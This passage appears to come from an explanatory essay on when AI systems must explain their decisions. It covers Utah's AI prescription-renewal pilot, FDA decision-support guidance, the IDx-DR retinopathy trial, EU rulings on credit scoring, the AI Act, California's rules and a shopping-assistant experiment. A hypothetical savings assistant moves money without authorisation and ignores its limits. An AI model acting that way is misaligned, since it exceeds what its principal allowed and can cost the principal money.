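| 2 | Next 1,000 patients: doctors review every decision afterwards | 500 patients: doctors review prescriptions afterwards, every day |
| 3 | Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month | Doctors review a sample each week |

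Doctronic was still in the first stage about seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That article describes the second stage as a check of 10% of cases, which would be much less than the agreement requires. The agreement's original term was 12 months from signing, with one possible extension of up to a year. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots in early October 2026.

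In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. The system referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor. When it did so for clinical reasons, reviewers thought it was right 69% of the time and too cautious the rest. At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce about 22 renewals that neither doctor would have approved, and in the second stage those patients could receive their tablets before anyone noticed.

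These figures are encouraging but limited. The sample was small, the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the 97% figure allows the system two chances to find a doctor who agrees. Doctors also disagree with each other, so the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sensibly expects companies to compare disagreement between AI and doctors with disagreement among doctors. Another problem is that the reviewers judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, a doctor reviewing a blood thinner prescription might not know about the fall either. The Office's May 2026 *Policy Memorandum* examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records, which could reveal some of these omissions.

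In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, arguing that every refill calls for a fresh clinical assessment and complaining that it had heard about the pilot only after the launch. The state refused, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026), but it has since set up a joint working group with the board. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence yet of benefits. Doctors were still authorising every renewal at that point, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence of how the system would perform alone.

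Consent is a harder question in Nolla's pilot because a first prescription, unlike a renewal, doesn't build on an earlier conversation with a human prescriber. If the courts treated Nolla's system like a doctor, someone would have to explain the material risks of the cream and the reasonable alternatives, including no treatment. An app could do this quite well, since acne treatments have well-known side effects and the system chooses only from treatments approved in advance.

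### How far the analogy holds

Consent to surgery protects the body, so Anna Mohr could sue over an operation that went well because the surgeon performed it without her permission. Few savers would sue over an unauthorised transfer that earned them an extra £100, and those who did would struggle to show a loss. They could still reasonably object, because an assistant that ignored its limits once might do so again and lose them money. But the law has less reason to be strict about money than about surgery.

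Surgical consent also usually covers one operation that will happen soon. Utah's pilot is fairly similar, since the patient asks for each renewal, each lasts at most 90 days, and the patient must see a clinician after a limited number of them. Version (c) of the savings assistant might move money for years based on one conversation, and Mills doubts that this kind of one-off consent is enough. A surgeon whose patient had waited a year for an operation would be expected to check that nothing had changed, and the assistant should do the same before it locks up the money again.

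The surgeon's freedom to go beyond the patient's consent also depends on the patient being unconscious. An AI delegate can nearly always send a message, so it should rarely need to guess what its principal would want. If it can't get an answer in time, Marshall v Curry and Murray v McMurchy suggest how far it should go. An assistant that sees a thief emptying a saver's account at three in the morning could freeze the account, but moving the money to a bank with a better rate can wait until the saver wakes up.

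## Medical software that shows its basis or proves its performance

Doctors can judge medical advice better than most patients can, and US law relies on this. Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment to a doctor can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can check the basis for the recommendation. Software that makes the diagnosis itself can't qualify for this exemption, and its maker has to show that it works.

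### Four conditions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much of the software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals (now section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act). To qualify, software must meet four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current, non-binding interpretation of these conditions.

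| Condition | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals or patterns from sensors | Uses a radiologist's written report | Analyses the scan itself |
| 2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines | Uses one blood glucose result | Uses a stream of readings from a glucose monitor |
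| 3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional | Ranks arthritis treatments for a doctor | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient |
| 4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so not rely primarily on it | Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient fits the guidelines | Ranks depression treatments without providing the full studies behind the ranking |

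An explanation therefore helps only some software qualify. A program that reads scans or advises patients directly remains a device, however well it explains its output.

The FDA recommends meeting the fourth condition by telling the doctor who the software is for, what patient data it uses, how its developers built and tested it, and what is missing or unusual in this patient's data. In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program fails the condition because the doctor can't see which parts of the patient's record it considered, whether the training data included similar patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

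The kidney failure program qualifies because the doctor can read the guidelines and reach an independent view. This check works even if the software reached its recommendation another way, so it suits language models, whose stated reasons can be unreliable. An FDA official confirmed at a public meeting in March that software built on a language model can qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

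The condition is that the software is meant to let doctors review the basis for its output, so a hospital could use exempt software with excellent explanations that doctors never open. Developers may need to test whether users can review the basis, but at the March meeting the FDA had no specific tests to recommend.

### The 2026 revision

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The law did not change. The agency used to count urgency against software under both the third and fourth conditions, but now considers urgency only under the fourth.

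A bigger change concerns software that offers a single recommendation. The FDA still thinks such software fails the third condition because it directs the doctor instead of providing options. But the agency does not intend to enforce the rules on devices if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy could cover a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

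The FDA's commissioner said the revision would cut unnecessary regulation. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency did not seek public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) plays down the change because many existing policies remain.

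The new policy makes the explanation more important. When software recommends one antibiotic instead of ranking four, the doctor has to think of the alternatives unaided and may miss one that would suit the patient better. The doctor also needs to be able to check the developer's decision that no other option is appropriate. The software could help by listing the main alternatives and why they were unsuitable, but the FDA's recommended disclosures don't include this.

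### When there is no time to check

Whether an explanation is useful can depend on how soon the doctor must act. The FDA's new policy can cover software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events from their weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. Software that uses the same information to predict an event in the next 24 hours fails the fourth condition, because the doctor would not have time to consider the basis for the prediction. Sepsis alarms fail for the same reason. The FDA adds that not every prediction about the next 24 hours fails, so the test is how quickly the doctor has to decide.

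The agency also worries about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A doctor may follow bad advice, or may fail to act because no alert appeared. Explanations can do little about the second mistake, because a missing alert has no explanation to read. The FDA believes urgency makes the bias worse, though Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticises the agency for citing only one paper on the subject, from 2004.

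Software for urgent decisions is still legal, but it counts as a device, so the FDA can require evidence that it works. The law relies on testing when doctors have no time to review the software's reasons. The same approach makes sense for urgent decisions by AI delegates. When the savings assistant freezes an account overnight to stop a thief, an explanation is of little use to a saver who is asleep. It would help more if the provider had measured how often such freezes are false alarms.

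### The trial of IDx-DR

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. "Autonomous" means no doctor interprets the photographs before it gives a result. Patients who test positive are referred to an eye specialist.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of 900 people with diabetes but no history of diabetic eye disease, enrolled at 10 primary care sites. Staff at the sites photographed patients' eyes for the software to assess, after four hours of training. Specialist photographers took more detailed images of the same patients, which a reading centre in Wisconsin graded as the standard for comparison. The developers locked the software before the trial, so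 they couldn't adjust it to fit the results.

The researchers could fully analyse 819 patients. "Disease" here means more than mild retinopathy, or swelling at the centre of the retina.

| Reading centre's grading | System detected disease | System did not detect disease |
|---|---|---|
| Disease (198 patients) | 173 | 25 |
| No disease (621 patients) | 65 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, the system detected 87.2% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without it (its specificity). Both figures exceeded the targets the researchers had discussed with the FDA, which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. But the margin of error for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target.

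Another 40 patients had no complete grading from the reading centre. If the system had been wrong about every one of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. That is still higher than in earlier studies, where eye doctors who examined patients directly detected between 33% and 73% of cases. Abràmoff founded the company that made IDx-DR, but the reading centre's gradings provided an outside standard.

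The trial measured how often the system was right and how often it could produce a result. It did not test whether a doctor could follow the system's reasons. IDx-DR has separate detectors for signs such as small haemorrhages, which Abràmoff and colleagues expect to make it more robust, but the trial's targets concerned only the final result.

Referral also lets specialists catch some of the system's mistakes, because they see everyone who tests positive, including the 65 patients with false positives. But the 25 patients whose disease the system missed would not routinely be examined again until their next screening. About one in 23 patients with a negative result had the disease, although the trial deliberately recruited extra high-risk patients.

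IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. The FDA cleared two competitors for the same disease, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the maker of AEYE-DS, report on three trials of the system with more than 1,200 patients in total. LumineticsCore's maker has also tested a version with a handheld camera at eight primary care sites, and *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* notes that the FDA again advised on how to measure success.

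According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians who use it, which is still unusual. This is reasonable because a primary care doctor can't be expected to catch the system's mistakes.

### Whether reliability is enough

The philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that regulators should care more about a system's tested reliability than about whether anyone can explain it, and should restrict each system to the tasks on which it has proved reliable. He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that researchers still aren't sure how lithium stabilises mood. Theories about why a treatment should work have also often been wrong.

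Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021) go further in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, arguing that current explanation methods can mislead doctors about individual patients. One common method, the heat map, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. On a chest X-ray, it might highlight an area containing both a patch of pneumonia and the edge of the heart. The map does not show which of these the software used, or whether it relied on some quirk of the X-ray machine. Doctors will tend to assume that the software used whatever they would have used.

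A later experiment supports this concern. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When heat maps accompanied the biased predictions, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

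Critics of relying on accuracy correctly object that average accuracy doesn't show which patients the system gets wrong. This matters to the 25 people whose disease IDx-DR missed. It's not clear that an explanation would have identified them either, but a specialist's second reading of the photographs probably would have found some of them. The objection therefore supports independent checks more than explanations.

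Accuracy can also change when the patients or conditions do. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had achieved a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test, about 10 percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the tougher comparison, since the reading centre had better photographs that showed more of the retina. If a company had advertised the laboratory figure, the claim would have been true, but the test behind it was too easy.

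The best argument for explanations is that they can reveal faults that are also present in the test data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a system that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data, but only because hospitals had given those patients more intensive care. Testing the system on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, but using it to decide whom to send home could have been fatal. Researchers found the problem because they could read the system's rules.

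London's restriction to tested tasks partly answers this, because predicting who will die under normal care is a different task from deciding who needs care. But somebody has to notice the difference, and readable rules make that easier. Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that explanation methods can help developers and auditors find such faults, but they object to relying on those methods to justify a decision about one patient.

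A patient may also want grounds to challenge a result. For an eye test, the photograph and a second opinion would probably help more than an account of how the software weighed each pixel. Patients need to know what the test covered. In the trial, six people with a possible sign of glaucoma tested negative, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of them had the disease. IDx-DR was not designed to look for glaucoma, so those patients should hear that a negative result does not mean their eyes are healthy.

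### Testing systems that can say anything

IDx-DR answers one question, and a reading centre can check the answer, whereas a medical chatbot may receive any question and give any answer. In August 2026 the FDA asked for views on how to evaluate such systems. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, does not set policy.

The FDA's discussion paper rates risk on two scales, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One runs from providing information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the consequences of a wrong output. The FDA suggests that the evidence it requires could increase with the overall risk. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples. Software that autonomously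 prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than software that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. But software that only advises someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is also high-risk.

Whether users can check an output still matters under this scheme. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that even software that only provides a measurement can pose a significant risk if its users can't tell whether the measurement is correct. For the same reason, software for patients may rank as riskier than software for doctors. According to Innolitics, adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive.

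RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA is considering an approach to evaluation loosely based on how doctors qualify. Developers would first test the finished product, not just the underlying model, on abilities such as recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty and answering consistently. AI agents would also have to stop for human approval before irreversible actions. Developers would then confirm the test results with anything from old patient records to a new clinical trial, depending on the risk.

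Many medical questions have no single correct answer, so the paper suggests comparing the system with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with a median clinician. Such a comparison is weaker evidence than the IDx-DR trial provided. In that trial, the reading centre in Wisconsin had better images than the software. But a panel that reads a chatbot's conversation with a patient may, like the doctors who reviewed Utah's prescription renewals, know only what the software asked about. A system could also match the median doctor's error rate while making stranger mistakes that patients and doctors are less likely to catch.

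The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared, strongly favours this because early trials are expensive and test only one version of a product. Monitoring could catch problems that no trial would find, but the first patients would bear more of the risk, and they should at least be told.

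The paper attracted more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because developers are best placed to evaluate them.

Few precedents exist so far. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. MedTech Dive, however, wrote after the August paper that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The two sources may be counting different things, since UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol runs behind it. This design is promising for AI delegates because a company can test a fixed protocol much more thoroughly than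 a conversation.

The savings assistant's job is also open-ended, but parts of it have right answers. Its provider could test whether it reads interest rates correctly, identifies withdrawal penalties and stays within its mandate. If it did these things reliably, the saver wouldn't need to know how. Whether an account suits the saver is harder to test, because the answer depends on when the saver will need money for the roof. The provider could invent 1,000 savers with known plans and check which accounts the assistant chose for them, but this would only show how well it uses the facts it has. Before the assistant locks up the £20,000, the real saver still needs to see what withdrawal date its choice is based on.

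## European law on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a fuller right to an explanation when software makes an important decision about them without human involvement. This supports the view that explanation duties should grow with autonomy. But the right belongs to the person the decision concerns, who is usually not the software's principal.

Suppose Petra, who lives in Germany, asks a bank for a €12,000 loan to repair her roof. The bank buys her credit score from a credit bureau and refuses the loan because the score is low. The bureau's file wrongly shows an unpaid phone bill of €400, which lowered the score. The bureau works for the bank, so Petra is an affected person, and the duties that agents owe their principals don't help her.

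### The right against purely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats the article as a general prohibition, so such a decision can be unlawful even if the person affected hasn't objected.

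There are three exceptions. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to have a human step in, give their view and contest the decision.

If Petra asks, Article 15(1)(h) requires the company to tell her that it makes automated decisions, give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences for her. Other articles require companies to give similar information unprompted around the time they obtain someone's data, usually in a privacy notice. If a bank employee had assessed Petra's application instead, she could still see the data the bank held about her, but the GDPR wouldn't clearly entitle her to the logic. Her right to an explanation therefore increases all at once when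 a human is no longer involved in the decision.

A principal can also be the person a decision concerns. When the savings assistant locks up the £20,000 without asking, the saver might have rights against the provider under rules like these. The provider would probably rely on the saver's contract or consent, and would then have to offer a human review and explain the decision on request.

### When a score is a decision

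The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a woman in much the same position as Petra. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit bureau involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

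SCHUFA was in effect claiming to be an advisor. The Court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It relied on a German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court did not rule that SCHUFA's scoring was unlawful, because the German court still had to determine whether national law authorised it.

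The judges worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would not have to explain its score. The bank might have to explain the refusal, but it generally wouldn't know how the bureau had calculated the score. Neither company would then be both able and required to explain it to Petra.

The ruling undermines any rule that ties explanation to a system's formal role. SCHUFA did not refuse anyone a loan, and the outcome would have been the same if a bank employee had signed every refusal letter. An advisor whose advice people always follow is in effect deciding. Version (b) of the savings assistant asks for approval, but if the saver approves 99 out of 100 transfers without reading the details, the assistant is in effect choosing the accounts.

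Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders use the score, and that the Court didn't set a percentage for how much influence is enough. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores, while another also looks at their payslips and refuses 60%. The bureau calculates Petra's score the same way for both, but she has a much better claim to an explanation if she applied to the first. She can't easily find out which kind of bank she applied to, and the bureau may not know either.

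A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the bank's staff are deferring to the score, since they may study every file and agree because the score is usually right. A better test would be to mix some files with wrong scores into their usual work and count how many they catch. If they caught nearly all of them, they would be making the decisions themselves, even if they agreed with 98% of ordinary scores. If they followed most of the wrong scores, as participants in the Wharton experiment did with wrong advice, it would be hard to call the score mere information.

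### What the explanation must contain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose after a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company later told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

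An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, another court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. It also included other scores produced by the same rule over about a year, so that CK could check the explanation.

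The CJEU held that CK could require a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the company had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company also could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse for explaining nothing.

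The Court reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi had argued in 2017 that the GDPR gave people no binding right to have a particular decision explained, because that right appears only in the preamble. The Court used the preamble to interpret Article 15 and found "a genuine right to an explanation", covering how the system works and the result it reached.

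The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed with different data. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Huang and Grote consider an inefficient way to find errors. Petra's case shows why the choice of counterfactual matters.

| What the bureau tells Petra | Enough under the ruling? | Would she discover the false bill? |
|---|---|---|
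| "We gave all your data equal weight" | No | No |
| The full scoring formula | No | Only if she also had her data and could do the calculation |
| "With €300 more income a month, you would have scored high enough" | Possibly | No |
| "We recorded an unpaid phone bill of €400. Without it, you would have scored high enough" | Probably | Yes |

The explanation about income might lead Petra to look for a better-paid job when she should be calling the phone company. The Court says people can check for mistakes by using their separate right to see the data a company holds about them. Petra should therefore ask for both the data and the explanation, but few applicants would know to do this, so it would be better for the bureau to send them together.

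The ruling gives people less help with checking whether an explanation is true. The Austrian court had warned that the right would be useless if companies could get away with incorrect information. The CJEU said Dun & Bradstreet must explain why its actual assessment differed from the result it had reported to CK, but did not give her the means to verify the answer herself. The requirement to explain what the company "actually applied" is still demanding for systems built on language models, because a plausible reason that had played no part in the refusal would not meet it.

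The case also took a long time, with more than five years between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment. If Petra's case took as long, even an excellent explanation would come too late to be much help with her roof.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK anything more. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A company that wants to withhold trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case. This weighing should not leave the person with no information at all.

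The bureau might be able to keep the exact weights in its formula from Petra, because competitors could copy them. It would find it much harder to justify hiding the phone bill, which is information about her. An authority that had seen the formula could also check whether the bureau's explanation was true. English judges do something similar when they read trustees' papers in private, but in both cases someone usually has to complain first.

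### The AI Act's duties to different people

The EU's AI Act adds duties owed to different people. It treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The table covers the case where the bank runs the scoring software itself, which makes the bank the deployer.

| Article | Who benefits | What they should get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The bank | Enough transparency to interpret the score and use it properly | 2 December 2027 |
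| 14 | The bank's staff who oversee the software | The ability to understand, override and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| 50 | Anyone dealing directly with an AI system | Word that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Petra | The AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, though this is open to dispute |

Article 14 is the only one of these that expressly depends on autonomy. It requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Petra doesn't receive any of this information, but she might benefit if it helped the staff notice the false bill. Under the part of the article reproduced by activeMind.legal, staff must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness and explanations may not achieve much, since heat maps did little to help clinicians using a biased model.

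Article 50 requires much less. If Petra applies through a chatbot, she must be told that it is an AI system, by the first interaction at the latest according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The European Commission lists AI agents among the systems covered. The article also requires companies to label some AI-generated content, but neither duty requires the bank to explain why it refused Petra.

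Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made using AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of high-risk system, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It can therefore apply even when a human made the final decision. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it mainly covers decisions that the GDPR doesn't.

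European law is therefore a weaker model for explanation duties that grow with autonomy than the GDPR alone would suggest. The GDPR entitles Petra to an explanation if software refuses her by itself, and Article 86 would entitle her to one if an employee refuses her on the basis of the software's output. Removing the employee would still give her stronger rights to contest the decision and have a person review it, but might not change the explanation much.

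Article 86 fits less well if the bank only buys a score from a credit bureau, because the bureau might then be the deployer while the bank takes the decision. A court might have to apply the reasoning in SCHUFA to prevent the same gap in protection.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. These sections contain Articles 13 and 14, and deployers' duty under Article 26 to tell people when high-risk AI is used in decisions about them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and other uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

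The Omnibus kept Article 50's start date. Only systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 got extra time, until 2 December 2026, to comply with the rule on machine-readable marks for AI-generated content. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the rule itself as postponed until December.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, either. On paper, Petra has been able to use it since August 2026. But the article refers to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. A bank could reasonably argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. Petra could reply that the Act lists credit scoring in an annex that the Omnibus left in place, and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 too.

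The bank probably has the better argument, because the Act also exempts older systems. If a high-risk system was on the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act generally applies to the companies that make or use it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A private bank that kept its old scoring software unchanged might therefore never owe Petra an explanation under Article 86. For now, she would do better to rely on the GDPR.

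### When one task affects many people

An AI agent that handled the whole loan application would affect people other than Petra. It might email her employer to confirm her salary, look up the credit history of the partner who shares her mortgage, buy the credit score, refuse the loan and write the letter telling her. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's legal duties depend much more on where it operates, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects than on how it works inside. The paper recommends that providers start by listing all the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

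For the loan agent, the inventory would show that the employer should be told that the email comes from an AI system, unless this is obvious. The partner has rights over the data the agent looked up, and Petra is entitled to an explanation of the refusal. The bank's staff need to be able to follow and stop the whole process. A single report sent to everyone would either reveal the partner's debts to the employer or be too vague to help Petra.

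Chains of actions also make it hard to tell which step was the decision. Suppose the agent marks Petra's file as suspicious at its third step because the salary on her payslip doesn't match the employer's reply. If every later step follows from that mark, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the mark could itself be a decision. An explanation of the last step alone might cover only the rule that suspicious applications fail, but Petra would need to know about the payslip mismatch.

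Nannini and colleagues also conclude that high-risk agents can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Such an agent would also have trouble with the GDPR. If it treated payslips differently in March and June and there was no record of the change, the bank couldn't tell Petra which procedure it had applied to her. The study is a legal analysis by compliance specialists and doesn't measure how often agents drift. It also predates the adoption of the Omnibus, but the need for an inventory doesn't depend on the dates.

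### California's test of human involvement

California also makes the duty to explain depend on a system's autonomy, but it tests for autonomy differently. The California Privacy Protection Agency finalised its rules on automated decisions in September 2025. Businesses already using the technology for significant decisions, including those about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare, must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement.

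A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it and any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human's decision, but the agency dropped this after businesses objected.

The Californian test depends on how the reviewer works, while the SCHUFA test depends on how strongly the score determines the result. If a bank employee studied each file and agreed with 98% of the scores, the bank would fall outside California's rules, but the score might still be a decision under European law. California's approach is fairer to careful reviewers and easier for a business to apply to itself. However, it also makes it easier for a bank to appear compliant by writing procedures that require analysis, even if its employees don't have time to do it. An employee who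 gets through 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

Where the rules apply, people receive notice beforehand and can often opt out. They can also ask about the system's logic and how the business used its output. Businesses may leave trade secrets out of the answer, whereas a European company that wants to withhold trade secrets must submit them to an authority or a court.

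If Petra lived in California, these rules would probably do little for her, even though they mention lending. The state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, which includes much of what a bank collects from loan applicants. She would rely instead on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Whether a person or software made the decision, the Act requires lenders to give the specific main reasons for a refusal or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. A reason such as "overdue debts" would be enough to make her suspicious.

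For people in Petra's position, this is a better starting point than a right that depends on the system's autonomy. She can't see whether anyone at the bank read her file, and she shouldn't have to prove that nobody did before she can find out about the phone bill. OQ's dispute over whether her score counted as a decision lasted more than five years. Autonomy is a better reason to give people a human review, because when software decides alone, no one has had a chance to notice the mistake.

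## Shopping assistants that recommend or buy

Experiments are needed to show how legally required explanations affect the people who read them. *When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment, led from the University of Patras in Greece, with an online shopping assistant. Sometimes the assistant only recommended products, and sometimes it put them in the basket itself. The researchers also varied how much the assistant explained.

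### The Patras experiment

The researchers recruited 80 adults and analysed results from 72. Each participant did three short tasks in a mock online shop with the help of a chat assistant. Everyone tried both an assistant that only recommended and one that acted. When the assistant only recommended, participants did the clicking. When it acted, it put the product in the basket, applied any coupon, chose the delivery option and moved on to a final review page, and participants could undo or change any of this.

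Half of the participants saw messages that stated only the recommendation or action. For the other half, the assistant also previewed its steps and gave a short reason, such as how the product met the price or delivery requirements. After each task, participants rated how much they trusted the assistant, how much in control they felt and how uneasy they were. Software logged every override, when a participant reversed one of the assistant's choices.

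| | Recommends, minimal message | Acts, minimal message | Recommends, with reasons | Acts, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.97 | 3.61 | 4.52 | 5.12 |
| Perceived control | 4.59 | 4.03 | 4.68 | 4.83 |
| Unease | 3.72 | 4.44 | 3.24 | 3.88 |
| Tasks with an override | 33% | 57% | 31% | 56% |
| Seconds per task | 177 | 150 | 180 | 150 |

With minimal messages, acting saved about 26 seconds per task. But it lowered trust by 0.345 points and perceived control by 0.614 points, after adjustment for the task and the order of the arrangements. It also tripled the odds of an override, though the share of tasks with an override rose less steeply, from 33% to 57%.

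Explanations raised trust by 0.552 points when the assistant recommended and by 1.513 when it acted, so participants who saw explanations trusted the acting assistant more than the advising one. Explanations also raised perceived control by 0.805 when the assistant acted, but had no reliable effect on it when the assistant recommended, probably because participants were already doing everything themselves. Participants were still uneasy when the assistant acted, whether or not they saw explanations.

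This lends some support to the view that explanation duties should grow with autonomy, because similar explanations helped people more when the assistant acted. However, explanations did not reliably reduce overrides. Participants who saw reasons trusted the acting assistant much more but corrected it in almost exactly the same share of tasks.

Eye tracking showed that when the assistant acted, participants who saw reasons took about half a second to look at the updated basket, compared with 0.85 seconds for the others. They also spent more of their time looking at the chat, and moved their eyes between the chat and the shopping controls about nine times per task instead of 13. The researchers suggest that explanations made checking more efficient. Participants may also have compared the chat with the basket less often because the explanations reassured them.

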